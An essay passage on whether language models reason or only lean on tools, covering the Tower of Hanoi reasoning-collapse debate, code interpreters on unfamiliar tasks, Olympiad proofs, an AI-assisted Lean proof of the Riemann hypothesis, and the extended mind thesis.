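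The obvious reply to Marcus is that the model learned to write the programs from training on text and code, and often from practice with the tool itself. Engineers built the interpreter and connected it, but nobody wrote a rule specifying which program totals a sales file. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who still thinks that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". His objection arguably doesn't apply to Python, because Python contains no handcrafted knowledge of sales or anything else a user might ask about.

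Experiments can separate these readings. If a model still writes its program but has no interpreter to run it, and its score falls sharply, then exact execution contributed something the network couldn't do itself. If a weaker model does worse with the same interpreter, then programming skill matters too. Problems with no published solution are the most informative, because those are where Marcus expects the code to go wrong. He argues that the system writing the code depends heavily on similarity to its training examples.

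### The Illusion of Thinking

Much of this argument has been about the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg to help and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models without tools. They gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens and had a simulator check every move. Claude was nearly perfect with 5 disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks and then fell to about zero. Near that point the models started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even when the prompt contained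 the solution method, accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests measured how much a model could write out more than how well it could reason. A complete answer for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, which at about 10 tokens a move is roughly 328,000 tokens, five times the limit. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, the rules make it impossible to get everyone across. Some of the reply's objections were correct, though Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing and Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, dismisses it as an error-ridden joke.

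They don't explain the collapse, though. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit. Lawsen accepts this in the revised text and suggests that the models chose to stop early, citing one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an incomplete list, but not an illegal move, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first error with 8 disks typically came around move 40. In River Crossing, the models failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and their main finding still holds.

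It is more doubtful that this finding reveals a fundamental limit. A small, constant error rate is enough to make the success rate fall sharply as disks are added. A model that gets 99% of moves right, with independent errors, solves the puzzle 73% of the time with 5 disks, 8% with 8 disks and 0.003% with 10 disks.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule this out by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes the random draw, and it still collapsed. But a model still makes a mistake at temperature zero when its most likely next move is wrong. Their better evidence is that Claude made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10 disks. An error rate that doesn't depend on puzzle size wouldn't produce that pattern.

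*LEAD* (2026) describes a test that supplies the best strategy and requires the model to write down the position of the disks after every move. Researchers can then tell whether the model chose a bad move or chose correctly and then made a mistake about where the disks were.

### What a correct solver shows

Lawsen also asked several models for a Lua program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of the list of moves. Accuracy was very high and the answers took under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. In Python, such a program is:

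```python
def hanoi(n, start, spare, target):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, target, spare)
        print("disk", n, "from", start, "to", target)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, target)
```

The program works for any number of disks, so a model that writes it has produced a general method, which a list of 31 correct moves wouldn't demonstrate. Shojaee and colleagues ask how anyone could expect a model to write complex code if it can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps. Lawsen's test suggests that a model can have one ability without the other, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write the code but failed at the steps.

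But this program is in many textbooks, so a model could reproduce it from memory. The Apple team excluded tools because the puzzles have well-known solutions, and a student who hands in the output of a mathematics program hasn't shown that they understand integration. The comparison is fair for this puzzle, but it would be less fair for a problem that the student had to work out how to program.

A small change to the rules would make the test harder to pass from memory. If disk 4 could never rest on the middle peg of a 15-disk puzzle, the textbook program would print illegal moves, because it stacks the 14 smaller disks there before it moves the largest one. The puzzle would still have a solution, in which every disk larger than disk 4 stops on the middle peg on its way to the final peg, but the shortest solution would grow from 32,767 moves to 2,834,351. A model that notices the problem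 and writes a new program has done some of the reasoning that the Apple team wanted to test, even if Python prints every move.

The planner doesn't have to come from the model. Marcus reports a study from Tufts University in which a robot system with a symbolic planner succeeded in 95% of attempts at a three-block version of the puzzle, compared with 34% for the best purely neural system. With four blocks, which neither kind of system had trained on, the figures were 78% and zero. As Marcus acknowledges, the researchers built that hybrid for the purpose. The study is good evidence for exact planning, but it does not show whether a language model can come up with the plan.

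### Later models on an unfamiliar problem

Koplow and colleagues ran an experiment closer to one that would settle this dispute. The hidden formulas in their term-by-term task are random, so no model can have memorized the answers. The table shows how often two 2026 models found the next term. For GPT-5.6 Sol with code at 255 terms, four server failures count as wrong answers.

| Earlier terms to take into account | GPT-5.6 Sol, text only | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, text only | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
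|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Models a year newer than those in the Apple study still collapsed when the calculation got long enough. GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 may handle longer calculations. Length hardly mattered when the models used code. There are only 220 possible next terms, so a short program can cancel the known terms and test every candidate against the examples. The models had to devise that program for a puzzle they are unlikely to have seen. This counts against Marcus's expectation that code fails on unfamiliar problems, though the programming techniques are common.

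The team also had two small Qwen models solve one step with the interpreter and then the next without it. The working program and its output were still in the context, and the models could revise their answers three times, but they got at most 0.4% right, about what guessing would give. As Marcus would predict, a correct program was nearly useless to these models without something to run it.

However, the two models differed in how well they used the same interpreter. With 127 earlier terms, the larger one often needed only one call, while the smaller one needed several rounds of running and fixing its code. Both readings are partly right on this task, because the interpreter made long calculations possible, and the model determined whether there was a good program to run.

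### Proofs without tools

Some of the best evidence about models comes from tests without an interpreter. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 of 42 points, which is gold-medal level. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access.

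A year earlier, Google DeepMind had reached silver-medal level with a system built around Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *Nature* published the paper on that result in November 2025, according to Lean's developer, Lean FRO. By then, models without a symbolic checker had scored higher. Their scores are evidence against the view that language models can reason only with symbolic help during the test. Marcus could still answer that symbolic programs may have helped produce the training data.

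The Olympiad results are consistent with the Hanoi results because the two tests require nearly opposite abilities. An Olympiad problem takes an idea that is hard to find, followed by a proof of a page or two. The Tower of Hanoi needs no new idea, but a solution for 10 disks has more than a thousand steps, and a single mistake makes it wrong. A model can be excellent at the first and unreliable at the second. Google's Olympiad score also depended partly on how the company ran the model, because its system explored several lines of reasoning in parallel.

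### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof "working with Claude" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, and a mathematician, a language model and a proof checker each had a part in it.

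According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction, beginning with an easier version of the setting and steering the work toward one that might allow two ideas to be combined. By Alpöge's account, Claude made a key suggestion near the end, so the model contributed to the mathematics itself. Software must also have written nearly all the Lean code, since a person typing one line every ten seconds, day and night, would need more than five years.

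Lean's role was to check the proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran several Lean proof checkers and confirmed that every step was valid. This answers Shanahan's worry about trust, because nobody has to trust the model's reasoning when a program that follows fixed rules has checked all of it. But a checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file. People still have to make sure that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis, just as somebody has to make sure that a program for monthly totals answers the user's question. The statement is easier to check than the proof because it is far shorter.

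Dividing the credit into percentages makes little sense. Without Lean, the result would have been an argument of more than 250,000 pages that no one could check. Without Claude, there would have been no late suggestion or 17 million lines, and without Alpöge, the search might have taken a different direction. An experimenter could test how far Claude gets on the same problem without guidance, but only with a version trained before the proof became public.

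The roles of human and model can also shift. In August 2026, Anthropic described an earlier result that came out of a request to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude produced the findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then studied the work to understand it, while Claude and another member of staff wrote the Lean version. "AI-assisted proof" could describe both cases, although the model took much more of the initiative in the earlier one.

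### Calculators and the extended mind

People also use tools, and we don't take this as evidence that they can't think. An accountant still gets credit for a sales report after using a spreadsheet to add up the sales. A teacher may ban calculators from an arithmetic test but allow them in a physics exam, because the two measure different skills. Similarly, testing a model without tools shows what it can calculate by itself, but not whether it can prepare a sales report when it has them.

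In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while other people recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it plays the same role for him that memory plays for others. If they are right, a model's files and interpreter might be part of whatever mind the system has, and the addition Python does would be the system's own thinking.

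Some tools fit the comparison with Otto's notebook better than others, because the notebook stores information but doesn't calculate. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes a similar tool, a search command that only lists the places where a pattern occurs in the input. Models that used it learned to work through logical graphs, doing the logic themselves and using the command to find their place. They could then handle graphs of 1,000 nodes, larger than those in their training.

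Clark also set three conditions: the resource must be reliably available, its contents must be easy to access, and the person must accept them more or less automatically. A sandbox that starts empty in every conversation fails the first condition, though one with permanent storage comes closer. A well-designed system should deliberately fail the third, because a tool result may be wrong, incomplete or planted by an attacker.

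Adams and Aizawa make the main objection in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, where they accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy". A thing can be connected to a thinker without being part of the thinking. A mathematician may need a pencil to do a sum, but that doesn't make the pencil part of the mathematician's thinking. Likewise, connecting a model to Python doesn't make Python's additions part of the model's reasoning.

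Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends Clark and Chalmers against this charge and against the complaint that they offer no test for what counts as cognitive. The comparison has an additional problem for language models, because people also disagree about whether a chat system has a mind to extend, while everyone in the debate agrees that Otto has one and disagrees only about where it ends. Attaching a notebook or an interpreter to a chat system can't settle whether it has a mind.
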